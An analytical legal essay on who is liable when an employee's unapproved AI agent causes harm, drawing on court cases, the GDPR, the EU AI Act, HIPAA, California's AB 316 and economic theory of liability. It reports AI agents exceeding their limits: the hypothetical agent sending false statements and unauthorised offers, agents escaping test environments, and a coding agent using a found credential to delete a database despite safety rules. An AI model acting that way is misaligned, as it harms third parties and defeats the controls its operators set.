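The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". AI is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong, and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce kept this conclusion from its draft. An employer can still be liable when an employee uses AI negligently, which Whittaker describes as no different from any other situation in which an employer answers for its staff.

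To win a negligence claim, the customer whom Dana's agent called insolvent has to show that Dana was careless, not just that the agent's email was wrong. A court would ask what a reasonable sales representative would have done. If Dana fell short of that standard and launched the agent within the scope of her employment, the distributor pays. If she met the standard, the distributor isn't liable for negligence on her part.

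Suppose instead that Dana had asked a junior clerk to write the letters, and the clerk had carelessly named the wrong company. The customer could base a claim on the clerk's carelessness, even if Dana had supervised the clerk well. If an agent writes the same sentence, the claim may fail, although the customer still loses $200,000. American courts would face the same difficulty, because an employer's vicarious liability there also normally depends on a wrong by an employee.

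The law firm Slaughter and May explains in its summary of the statement that a loss typically stays with whoever suffered it if nobody was at fault and no contract covers it.

### When an employee has been careful enough

Few employees who start an agent the way Dana did will be able to show that they took reasonable care. The taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless harm of that kind was unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's further comment that much depends on how closely someone supervised the system, or should have. Language models are well known for stating false things confidently, so someone who lets one write to dozens of customers while they sleep can hardly argue that a false statement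 was unforeseeable.

The taskforce presumably used "deployer" to mean whoever puts the system to use. That is the firm if the agent is approved, but it could be Dana alone if the agent is a shadow agent. The customer would then still need vicarious liability to hold the distributor liable.

The gap matters more when the employee took precautions but a fault in the vendor's software still caused the harm. The customer might then claim against the vendor, but *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the taskforce's view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. The customer could then lose against both.

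A defendant may also argue that the software's own choice broke the chain of causation between any human carelessness and the harm. The taskforce compared an autonomous AI with a child. Courts usually hold that a child's act does not break the chain, even when it is deliberate, so an adult who carelessly left a child with something dangerous can still be liable. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (2026), which represents lawyers for injured people, was less confident, however, and warned in its response to the consultation on the draft that if a court treated behaviour the system had learned for itself as a new intervening cause, there would be "a justice gap", with nobody liable. The child comparison seems to fit Dana's case better, since she launched the agent so that it would make choices without her, but no English court has yet adopted it for AI.

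Some claims don't depend on an employee's carelessness. The customer could allege that the distributor was negligent in letting staff connect any app they liked, but would have to show that the distributor had a duty to prevent purely financial loss to the customer. Certain relationships also create a non-delegable duty, which a party cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. The taskforce's example is a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the hospital could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) notes that such duties are rare. A distributor is unlikely to owe one to a customer over the wording of an invoice reminder.

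A defamation claim may help the customer more, at least in England, where a claimant doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless. The customer would have to show that the statement was likely to cause it serious financial loss, which may not be hard after it lost $200,000. It would also have to show that Dana or the distributor "published" the email. The taskforce's final version, unlike its draft, treats a person as a publisher if they participated in or authorised the publication. Mishcon de Reya says that a manual review of the text before it goes out makes this more likely, as does a deliberate decision to use AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business.

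Neither fits Dana well, because she reviewed nothing and the emails went to several customers, not to the public. But she authorised the agent to write to those customers on the firm's behalf, and a court could find that this was enough. Her care would then matter much less, and the distributor could be vicariously liable for the defamation. In the United States, a claimant must generally prove at least negligence, so the gap in liability would return there.

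### The argument that the software acted alone

Firms have already tried to deny responsibility for what their software told the public. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because it did not allow claims after the journey, as another page of its website explained.

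Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot had given a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal inferred this lack of care without much evidence about how the chatbot was built or tested.

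The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, rejected a more developed version of the defence on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website. When asked whether the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said they were. Neither had completed the specialist training. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law.

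Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on any particular answer. An outside contractor had built the chatbot and, according to the company, had trained it only on the company's own texts, which did not contain the false claims. The court was prepared to assume that the chatbot was largely autonomous, but still found for the association because the company had started the system and had enough influence over it. As evidence of that influence, the court noted that after the association complained, the company had an instruction added to the chatbot and a filter put on the word for "specialist", and the false answers stopped. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the result is that a company's chatbot answers count as the company's own conduct.

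The judges also rejected the argument that readers know chatbots make mistakes. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they regard machines as less prone to error. They did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German rulings may be early signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. That goes a little further than the rulings. The Hamm court ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay €260 in costs, and German law requires fault for damages but not for an order of that kind. The court also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. As of June, DLA Piper had found no similar decision in the United States, though California has already passed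 a law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

In both cases the firm had chosen the software and put it on its own website for customers to use. Dana's distributor did neither. It could not have added a filter to an agent it didn't know about, so the evidence that persuaded the Hamm judges would be missing. The taskforce's approach to false statements raises the same problem. Slaughter and May report that a business could be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, and that the court should look for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment. The distributor made no such decisions about this agent. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise firms to tell users that a chatbot is AI and may be wrong, which a firm can't do if it doesn't know it has one.

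Under the Hamm court's reasoning, the distributor could still be liable through Dana. She started the agent and chose its instructions, so its emails would count as her own conduct. The customer would then have an ordinary claim based on an employee's conduct, and the distributor would have to argue that Dana acted outside the scope of her employment, where its position is weak.

Moffatt's position also differs from that of the customer whom Dana's agent called insolvent. Moffatt relied on what the chatbot told him, while the customer lost money because other people believed the agent's email. Misrepresentation would better suit a claim by one of those people, such as a buyer who cancelled a profitable order from the customer because of the email.

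### Amazon v Perplexity

The first decision by a US federal appeals court about an agent came on 4 August 2026, in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon's website for a user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to click, and only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise the product, and Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

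Amazon's case against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, set that order aside because Amazon was unlikely to win. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. In September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

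McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. The ruling concerned only a preliminary order, and the case has gone back to the district court.

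An agent like Dana's may not fit the ruling, because it runs on the vendor's computers and connects to her mailbox from there, while she is asleep and her browser is closed. The Ninth Circuit distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v Power Ventures*, in which it had held a company liable under the same Act for causing messages to be sent on Facebook's site. Ropes & Gray expect the result might differ for an agent that communicates directly with someone else's servers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, thinks a provider that does enough to help its users could become the legally relevant actor, though nobody can yet say how much help is enough.

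The court also left the position of users unsettled. If the user accesses the site, the user is also the obvious person to sue. In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Before the appeal, IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argued that Amazon's real complaint was against its customers, since a principal is responsible for its agent's conduct.

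This result is awkward for an employer. One of the distributor's customers might accept invoices only through its own online portal, under terms that forbid automated access, and Dana's agent might log in with the distributor's account. The customer's contract would be with the distributor, not the vendor. A claim for breach of that contract would not require anyone to have been careless, and the distributor could not easily avoid it by explaining that the agent was a tool Dana had chosen.

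### Four proposals for filling the gap

Scholars have proposed several ways to hold someone responsible for an agent's mistakes without proving that its user was careless. Most of these proposals are meant for agents that firms officially use, and they work less well when the firm didn't know it had an agent.

The simplest approach is to treat the agent like an employee. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend *respondeat superior* to agents that act on behalf of designers or users. A court would ask whether the agent's conduct would have been careless if a human had done it. Telling customers, without checking, that a solvent company is insolvent would surely count as careless. The main attraction of this approach is that the victim would get the same answer whether a clerk or an agent had written to the customers.

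But a court would have to decide whose employee the agent is. The distributor did not hire it, and Dana had no authority to hire staff. If the agent "works for" its user, that user may be Dana, who can't pay $200,000. To hold the distributor liable, the court would have to make it answer for Dana, and Dana answer for the agent, although neither Dana nor the distributor had been careless. A court could do this, because the work was the distributor's, but doing so would go further than treating an approved agent as a member of staff.

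Yao (2026) would treat an agent's drift from its task like an employee's detour. The detour rule comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which an English judge said that a master is liable if a servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant goes off "on a frolic of his own". Courts in both countries still ask how far the employee strayed. Dana's agent was chasing invoices when it mentioned another customer, attached the wrong file and offered the buyer a discount. By that measure, none of these acts was a frolic, so the distributor would answer for all three.

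The comparison works badly when an agent strays far from its task. An employee on a frolic has a purpose of their own, and the victim can still sue the employee. An agent that emailed an investment offer to every contact in the database would have no purpose of its own and no money. If the frolic rule applied, the employer would escape liability in exactly the cases where the agent had behaved most strangely, and nobody would be left to pay except perhaps the vendor. A court that adopted the idea would need a different limit, such as whether the user had given the agent the access that made the harm possible.

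Lee responds by looking at the vendors behind an agent, whom Lee calls "shadow principals". In agency law, a principal is the person for whom an agent acts. The term suits vendors that settle much of a product's behaviour before any customer uses it. Dana wrote a one-sentence instruction, but the vendor had already decided how the model was trained, whether the agent paused before sending, and what it did when two database records looked alike. On this view, it is odd to focus so much on Dana's instruction.

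The proposal fits the false statement best, since the vendor's software produced it. It fits the discount less well, because the vendor couldn't know what Dana was allowed to offer. The taskforce's conclusions also show that English law would have to change considerably to adopt the proposal. The taskforce thought the maker of a general-purpose model would rarely be liable for uses it couldn't foresee, while the developer of a narrowly targeted application was more exposed. So a vendor selling an agent specifically for chasing invoices would be easier to sue than one selling a general assistant, and employees who act without approval probably tend to pick the general kind. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce acknowledged that courts may struggle to hold providers liable as agents become more autonomous, unless tort law develops.

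The most radical proposal is to register agents as companies, or "A-corps". Each agent would act through a legal entity that could own money, make contracts and be sued. An agent with legal personality could commit a wrong of its own, which would remove the taskforce's reason for ruling out vicarious liability. Registration would also help victims find out which agent had harmed them, which is otherwise hard unless an insider comes forward. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems in a discussion paper on AI and the law, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*.

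A victim could recover little from a company with no assets, so an A-corp would need compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital. Someone would also have to register it. Dana ignored her employer's written ban because she wanted the invoices paid, and she probably would not have stopped to form a company. The scheme could work for shadow agents only if vendors had to register each agent before it could act, which would require legislation.

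*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) separates liability to people who voluntarily rely on an agent from liability to outsiders. Dana chose to rely on the agent, but the distributor and the customer who lost $200,000 did not. The distributor could at least have blocked the agent, which is the best argument for making it pay when nobody was careless. No court has yet accepted that argument for a shadow agent.

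### Whether the distributor must honour the discount

The discount raises different questions because a contract claim doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. The buyer accepted a 30% discount, worth $20,000, on goods listed at about $66,700. Dana had no permission from the distributor to offer it, so the buyer would have to rely on apparent authority rather than actual authority.

That depends on what the distributor did, not on what Dana or the agent said. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a manager who arranged ships for a company agreed to a three-year charter, which the other side knew was beyond his usual powers, and falsely assured them that he had obtained special approval. The House of Lords held that the company was not bound, because the only reason to believe in the approval was the manager's own word. So if the agent's email had said "my director has approved this", that alone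 wouldn't have helped the buyer.

However, the distributor helped make Dana look authorised by giving her the title of sales representative, an address on its own domain and a list of customers to deal with. If its representatives normally negotiate prices, a buyer could reasonably assume that she had authority to offer a discount, and an internal limit that nobody had told the buyer about would not matter. The buyer's history with the firm could change this. Someone who had bought from Dana for years and never received more than 10% off should probably have asked about her authority. So should a buyer who got the offer in the middle of a letter demanding payment of an old bill, where a discount would be unusual.

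The distributor is unlikely to succeed in arguing that it had made Dana look authorised, not a piece of software, and that Dana never made the offer. Courts usually interpret an offer as a reasonable recipient would, and this one looked like an email from Dana. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, software can also form a contract even if no individual has reviewed the terms. The Act doesn't specify whether a program that an employee brought in without permission acts for the employer, so the buyer still needs to show apparent authority.

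In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to reverse trades that programs had made without human review. After a fault, the programs had agreed prices about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he had not been trying to exploit one. That method suited software that did exactly what its programmer had specified. It is harder to apply to Dana's agent, because she had no particular price in mind when she launched it.

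Here the buyer was a person, which makes the question easier. A buyer can't hold a seller to an offer that the buyer knew was a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece, which came to about a third of the proper price. The court found that the buyer must have realised this was a mistake, and it refused to enforce the deal. A 30% discount is less obviously a mistake, because firms do offer such discounts to clear stock or win an order. If the agent had offered 90%, the distributor would have a much better defence.

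Even if Dana lacked apparent authority, the distributor could still bind itself afterwards by ratifying the deal, which means accepting it, in words or by conduct, once it knew the important facts. If a manager reads the email the next morning and tells the warehouse to ship at the lower price, the distributor has ratified the deal and can't later demand the other $20,000. If the warehouse ships automatically before anyone with authority to approve the discount has noticed it, the distributor has probably ratified nothing. But once such a person finds out, keeping the buyer's money without objecting will soon look like acceptance. Ratification covers the whole transaction, so the distributor can't keep the sale and reject only the discount.

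A distributor that wants to escape must therefore find out quickly and tell the buyer at once. That may be difficult with a shadow agent, because the offer is among Dana's sent messages and she may not want to mention it.

If the distributor escapes liability, the buyer may be able to sue Dana. Someone who claims to act for a firm without authority impliedly promises that the authority exists. English courts have enforced that promise since *Collen v Wright* (1857), even against people who honestly believed they had authority, and American law has a similar rule. Dana's care in setting up the agent would be no defence. She might argue that the promise was the agent's, but she had told it to write to customers in her name.

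## Statutes that make the organisation itself responsible

The claims against the distributor discussed so far depend on something Dana did or on how much authority she appeared to have. A statute can instead give the organisation a duty of its own. The victim then has to show that the organisation broke that duty, and it matters much less whether Dana was acting within the scope of her employment.

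EU data protection law most clearly makes the organisation itself responsible. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers firms established in the EU and many outside it that sell to people there, and the UK kept nearly the same rules after Brexit. The distributor is a controller under these rules because it decides why and how to use its customers' data.

### When a controller blames its employee

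Article 29 of the GDPR forbids anyone acting under a controller's authority to process personal data except on its instructions. Dana broke that rule when she gave a banned agent access to the customer database. But Article 32 requires the controller to keep data secure, and Article 32(4) requires it to take steps to ensure that its staff follow its instructions. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation. The controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

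The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024) decided whether a controller can meet that test by blaming an employee. A German lawyer had told juris, a legal database company, to stop using his data for marketing. It sent him personalised leaflets in January 2019 and another in May, after he had complained. He claimed the cost of hiring a bailiff and a notary, and compensation for losing control of his data. Juris replied that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might have ignored its instructions.

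The judges held that this was not enough. The law presumes that the controller is at fault unless it proves otherwise, and the controller must make sure that employees apply its instructions correctly. To avoid paying, it must show that no breach of its own data protection duties caused the damage. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the right to compensation would lose much of its effect. The judgment came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

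The distributor's written ban is the kind of instruction that juris relied on, so the distributor would also have to defend its settings, which let staff connect any outside app. Blocking such apps by default would have kept the agent out of Dana's mailbox and prevented the leak, so a causal link is very hard to deny. The distributor would have a better case if it had blocked the apps and Dana had got round the block by copying the database to a private account. According to the legal publisher Lexxion, the Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax authority that a data breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate.

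Each of the 2,000 people in the leaked file would still have to prove damage. A brief loss of control over their data can count, however slight the damage, and so can a fear that someone will misuse the data. A more serious breach by the firm does not increase the award. In Dana's case the claims average $40 each, too little for most people to sue over alone. A 2020 EU directive lets consumer groups bring such claims together.

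### Fines and private motives

Regulators can also fine the distributor up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches, and up to half that for breaches of the security duty.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21) that a regulator can fine a company without attributing the breach to a particular manager. Berlin's data protection regulator had fined a property company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data too long, and a German court had stopped the case because the regulator had not made that attribution. Under the ruling, a company answers for breaches by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management knew nothing about them, but the breach must be intentional or negligent. The words "on its behalf" leave a little of the scope question open, but Dana was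 collecting the firm's debts and so was plainly acting on its behalf.

The court applied the same fault requirement that day in *Case C-683/21* (2023), where the facts were closer to those of an unapproved agent. IAPP's *The CJEU rules on the liability of controllers* recounts that a Lithuanian public health body planned to buy an app and dropped the purchase for lack of money, but the app reached the public anyway. The regulator fined the health body, which argued that it had never authorised the release. The court held that the body could still be a controller unless it had expressly objected before the release.

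The distributor might argue that its written ban was an express objection. That argument is weak for the customer database, because the distributor built it and gave Dana access for her work. It is stronger for anything the vendor did with the file afterwards. Under the Lithuanian ruling, a controller does not answer for an outside processor that uses the data for its own purposes. If the vendor had kept the file to train its models, the distributor could reasonably argue that the vendor alone answers for that use.

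An employee's private motives can also shift responsibility. In its 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, presumes that staff who process data as part of an organisation's activities do so under its control. An employee who takes the data for their own purposes, for example to set up a rival business, becomes a controller for that use, but the employer must still have had adequate safeguards against it. So if Dana had acted out of spite, like the Morrisons employee, the distributor would have a better defence but could still be liable for leaving its systems open.

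Regulators do not have to fine every breach they find. In *Case C-768/21* (2024), a German savings bank's employee had repeatedly looked up a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, and the regulator took no action. The Court of Justice held, as Lexxion reports, that proof of a breach does not oblige a regulator to use its corrective powers. A distributor that revoked the agent's access, told the people affected and changed its settings would therefore have a fair chance of avoiding a fine, but these steps would not remove its liability to pay compensation.

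### Whether a firm "uses" an agent it has banned

The EU AI Act puts duties on deployers. It defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. Dana was using the agent for work, so the exception does not apply, but the definition leaves open whether the deployer was the distributor or Dana herself.

On the broad reading, the employer is the deployer whenever its staff use AI for its business. Darren Williams, the head of BlackFog, argues in TechRadar's *Shadow AI is a security problem* that the duties apply whether or not the firm formally approved the system. Otherwise, a firm could escape its duties with a ban it never enforced, which is also a concern in vicarious liability. The GDPR also supports this reading, since the judges in *GP v juris* treated employees as people "acting under the authority" of the controller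 even when they disobeyed it.

On the narrow reading, a firm has no authority over a system that it has forbidden and doesn't know about. In the GDPR the phrase describes the employee, whereas in the AI Act it describes the use of the system. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices lean towards this reading. They explain authority as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. They also treat an organisation, rather than its staff, as the deployer when the staff work within its procedures and under its control. The guidelines don't say what follows when an employee breaks those procedures, as Dana did, and no court appears to have decided the point by early December 2026.

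The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it is much more convincing for a firm that enforces its ban than for one that leaves its settings open or whose managers know about the agent. A regulator could reasonably find that a firm of the second kind had accepted responsibility for the use. If the regulator did not, Dana would be the deployer, with duties she could hardly carry out alone.

The answer matters little for now, because amendments in 2026 postponed the heaviest duties. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

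The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One of them forbids inferring employees' emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A manager who ran recordings of staff meetings through an unapproved tool to do this could expose the firm to a very large fine if the firm counts as the deployer. Since August 2026, deployers have also had to label deepfakes and some AI-written text about matters of public interest.

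The duty to train staff is less certain. Article 4 required deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and Williams treated that duty as still binding in August 2026, but the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to replace it with a task for governments. Williams also lists inventory and logging among the duties that began for deployers in August, but the articles he cites for record-keeping concern high-risk systems. His company sells tools for detecting unapproved AI, so he has a reason to read the Act broadly.

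Chasing invoices is not a high-risk use under the Act. The Act does require providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, but in Dana's case the provider is the vendor.

### Patient records in the United States

US federal law regulates data privacy by industry, with no general counterpart to the GDPR. The HIPAA health privacy rules apply to "covered entities" such as hospitals and health insurers, and to "business associates" that handle patient data for them.

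Under HIPAA, a covered entity is liable for a civil penalty when one of its agents breaks the rules (45 CFR 160.402(c)). "Agent" here is the legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf, and it includes members of the workforce. The agent must still have been "acting within the scope of the agency", which a court judges under federal common law.

Suppose Dana were a billing clerk at a hospital and had connected her agent to patient accounts. The hospital could argue that the ban put her outside the scope of her agency, and the regulator would reply that she was collecting the hospital's bills. But HIPAA's security rule also requires the hospital itself to analyse the risks to electronic records and control access to them. A regulator could penalise it for leaving outside apps unblocked without relying on anything Dana did.

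The hospital's liability for the vendor is harder to assess. Cohen Healthcare Law's *HIPAA Omnibus Rule Part 3* explains that a hospital can be liable for a business associate that is its legal agent, even if the two have a proper agreement, and that whether a business associate is an agent depends on the facts. A vendor that the hospital has never heard of and cannot instruct is unlikely to be its agent. But handing patient records to that vendor without an agreement would usually be a breach in itself.

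The size of the penalty depends on what the hospital knew and what it would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence", so a hospital that never checked its list of connected apps would gain little by saying it didn't know.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, came into force on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

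AB 316 changes the law less than it seems to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which such a defence had succeeded, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt. It also noted that claimants must still prove every element of their case. So the bill does not help the customer whom Dana's agent called insolvent if neither Dana nor anyone else was careless.

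Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. TechNet also warned that the bill would in effect create strict liability. The enacted law addresses much of this in a subsection that was not in the version the committees analysed. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". In a Californian lawsuit the distributor could therefore blame Dana or the vendor, but not the agent.

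The law does not settle who the defendant should be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) put the issue as "which humans (or corporations owned by humans) should be held responsible". A court would have to decide whether the distributor "used" an agent that it had banned, much as an EU regulator would have to decide whether it was a deployer. The distributor may not need the argument that AB 316 forbids, because the law still lets it accept that the agent was a tool and argue that Dana went beyond her job in using it.

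The committee wondered whether owners of "rogue" AI would claim that the AI had acted outside its authority, as employers sometimes say about their staff. AB 316 probably bars that claim when it is only another way of saying that the AI acted by itself. The committee did not discuss employers that blame the person who launched the AI.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law is simple, but it is powerful only if the claimant has already identified the right defendant.

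### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against a firm for its own unfair or deceptive practices, including poor data security. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". In his view, an agent that carries out an instruction is no more to blame than any other tool. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ferguson also said that when AI companies claimed to have lost control of a system, the audit trails later showed that the system had followed its instructions.

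Ferguson wants to use the FTC's existing powers rather than new laws. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, after AI agents escaped their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that firms will in effect need detailed logs of who authorised an agent's task and what limits applied. That goes too far, because Ferguson was giving his opinion at an event, and Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court ruling yet supports it.

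Ferguson's record also suggests he would be cautious. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake reviews. He did not think a company should answer for a general tool merely because customers could misuse it. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025. A vendor of general-purpose agents could cite that dissent if Dana's victims complained to the FTC.

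Ferguson's remarks would reassure the distributor less, although he was talking about AI developers. Brinsa uses the deletion of PocketOS's database to distinguish an agent's instructions from its access. PocketOS had given its coding agent explicit safety rules, but the agent found and used a credential that let it delete the data. The distributor has a similar gap between its written ban and its open settings, and an FTC investigator would probably care more about the settings.

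### Losses outside these laws

| Law | Whose conduct counts | Does scope of employment matter? | Can a victim sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The firm's own, as controller | Very little | Yes, if the data were about them |
| EU AI Act | The deployer's, which may be the firm or the employee | Unsettled | No |
| HIPAA | The covered entity's own, and that of its agents | Yes, for penalties based on an agent's acts | No |
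| AB 316 | The defendant's, under whatever law the claimant relies on | Yes, if the claim is for vicarious liability | Only with a claim under another law |
| FTC Act | The firm's own | Very little | No |

Victims who have no right to sue under a statute can sometimes use it as evidence in another claim. In 2014 Connecticut's highest court allowed a patient to rely on HIPAA's rules as evidence of how carefully a clinic should have handled her records. In Europe a similar argument about the AI Act would depend on each country's law, because the Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

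California's consumer privacy law is more generous to victims of data breaches. If a firm's poor security exposes certain sensitive details, such as social security numbers, each person affected can claim at least $100 without proving a loss. For 2,000 people, the total would be at least $200,000, more than double the $80,000 assumed in Dana's case. An ordinary list of names and addresses would not qualify.

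None of these laws imposes a duty on the distributor that clearly covers the other $220,000. The discount is a matter of contract. The GDPR protects individuals, so it does not cover the false statement about insolvency if the customer is a company. If the customer is a sole trader, the statement is inaccurate personal data. The trader could then claim the $200,000 under Article 82, and the distributor would have to prove that it was not responsible to avoid liability.

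US hacking law also has a gap. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is poorly suited to agents because it requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If Dana's agent had broken into a customer's payment system to check an invoice, neither Dana nor the distributor would have intended the access. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, that experts doubt whether current US law covers rogue agents, and that members of Congress are drafting bills.

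## Economic theory on whether liability makes firms look for hidden agents

Economists who study liability are mainly interested in how the prospect of paying for harm changes what people do beforehand. Liability for harm done by shadow agents could give a firm a reason to search for them, or a reason not to.

### Why economists would make the employer pay

Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, classifies vicarious liability as strict liability because the employer's own care is no defence. One argument for it is that most employees could not pay a large judgment. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can't lose more than $30,000, so they will take only as much care as a loss of that size would justify.

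Suppose Dana has $30,000. Reading the agent's emails before they go out would take time worth $1,000 a year to her and would cut the yearly chance of a $300,000 loss from 2% to 1%. Checking is worth doing because it would prevent $3,000 of expected harm a year. But if Dana alone is liable, she can lose no more than her $30,000, so checking saves her only $300 a year and she won't do it. If the distributor is liable, it has the full $3,000 to gain by making her check.

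Shavell found that a negligence rule gives people in this position a stronger incentive than strict liability, because taking proper care frees them from liability altogether. If Dana had $60,000, checking would save her $600 a year under strict liability, less than it costs her. Under a negligence rule, checking would remove the whole 2% risk of losing $60,000, saving her $1,200 a year, so she would check. With only $30,000, she would not check under either rule.

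Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, adds that employers are usually better than employees at bearing risk. A firm with many employees can expect its losses to average out, its shareholders can spread the remaining risk, and one insurance policy costs less to run than hundreds. But Sykes also explains that an employer that can't see how careful its staff are can only reward or punish results, and penalties have little effect on an employee who has no money. The distributor was in this position, since it could see neither the agent nor how carefully Dana had set it up.

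Economists also want the price of a firm's products to reflect the harm its business causes. An employer that pays only when an employee was careless avoids part of that cost. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites a proposal by the economists Polinsky and Shavell to make firms pay for accidents even when the employee took due care. That would close the gap in English and American law when an AI agent does harm and nobody was negligent.

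### Why a firm might prefer not to look

Arlen and Kraakman accept most of the case for making firms pay, but argue that strict liability can discourage a firm from monitoring its staff. Monitoring deters some wrongs, which reduces the firm's liability, but it also produces records of the wrongs that still happen, which help others prove a case against the firm. In one of their examples, the US government used a securities firm's own trading records and taped phone calls as evidence of wrongdoing.

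A hypothetical example shows how the two effects compare. A firm has 100 shadow agents, each with a 2% chance a year of doing $500,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $1,000,000 a year. Victims can trace 30% of the harms to the firm, which must pay for those in full, so its expected liability is $300,000 a year.

The firm could spend $50,000 a year looking for the agents. This would halve the harm to $500,000, because staff would launch fewer agents and the firm would disconnect some of the others. But the search would produce lists of apps, internal emails and incident reports that victims could obtain by suing. If victims could then trace 90% of the harm, the firm would pay them $450,000, bringing its yearly bill to $500,000 instead of $300,000. It therefore has a financial reason not to look, even though looking would reduce total losses, including the cost of the search, by $450,000.

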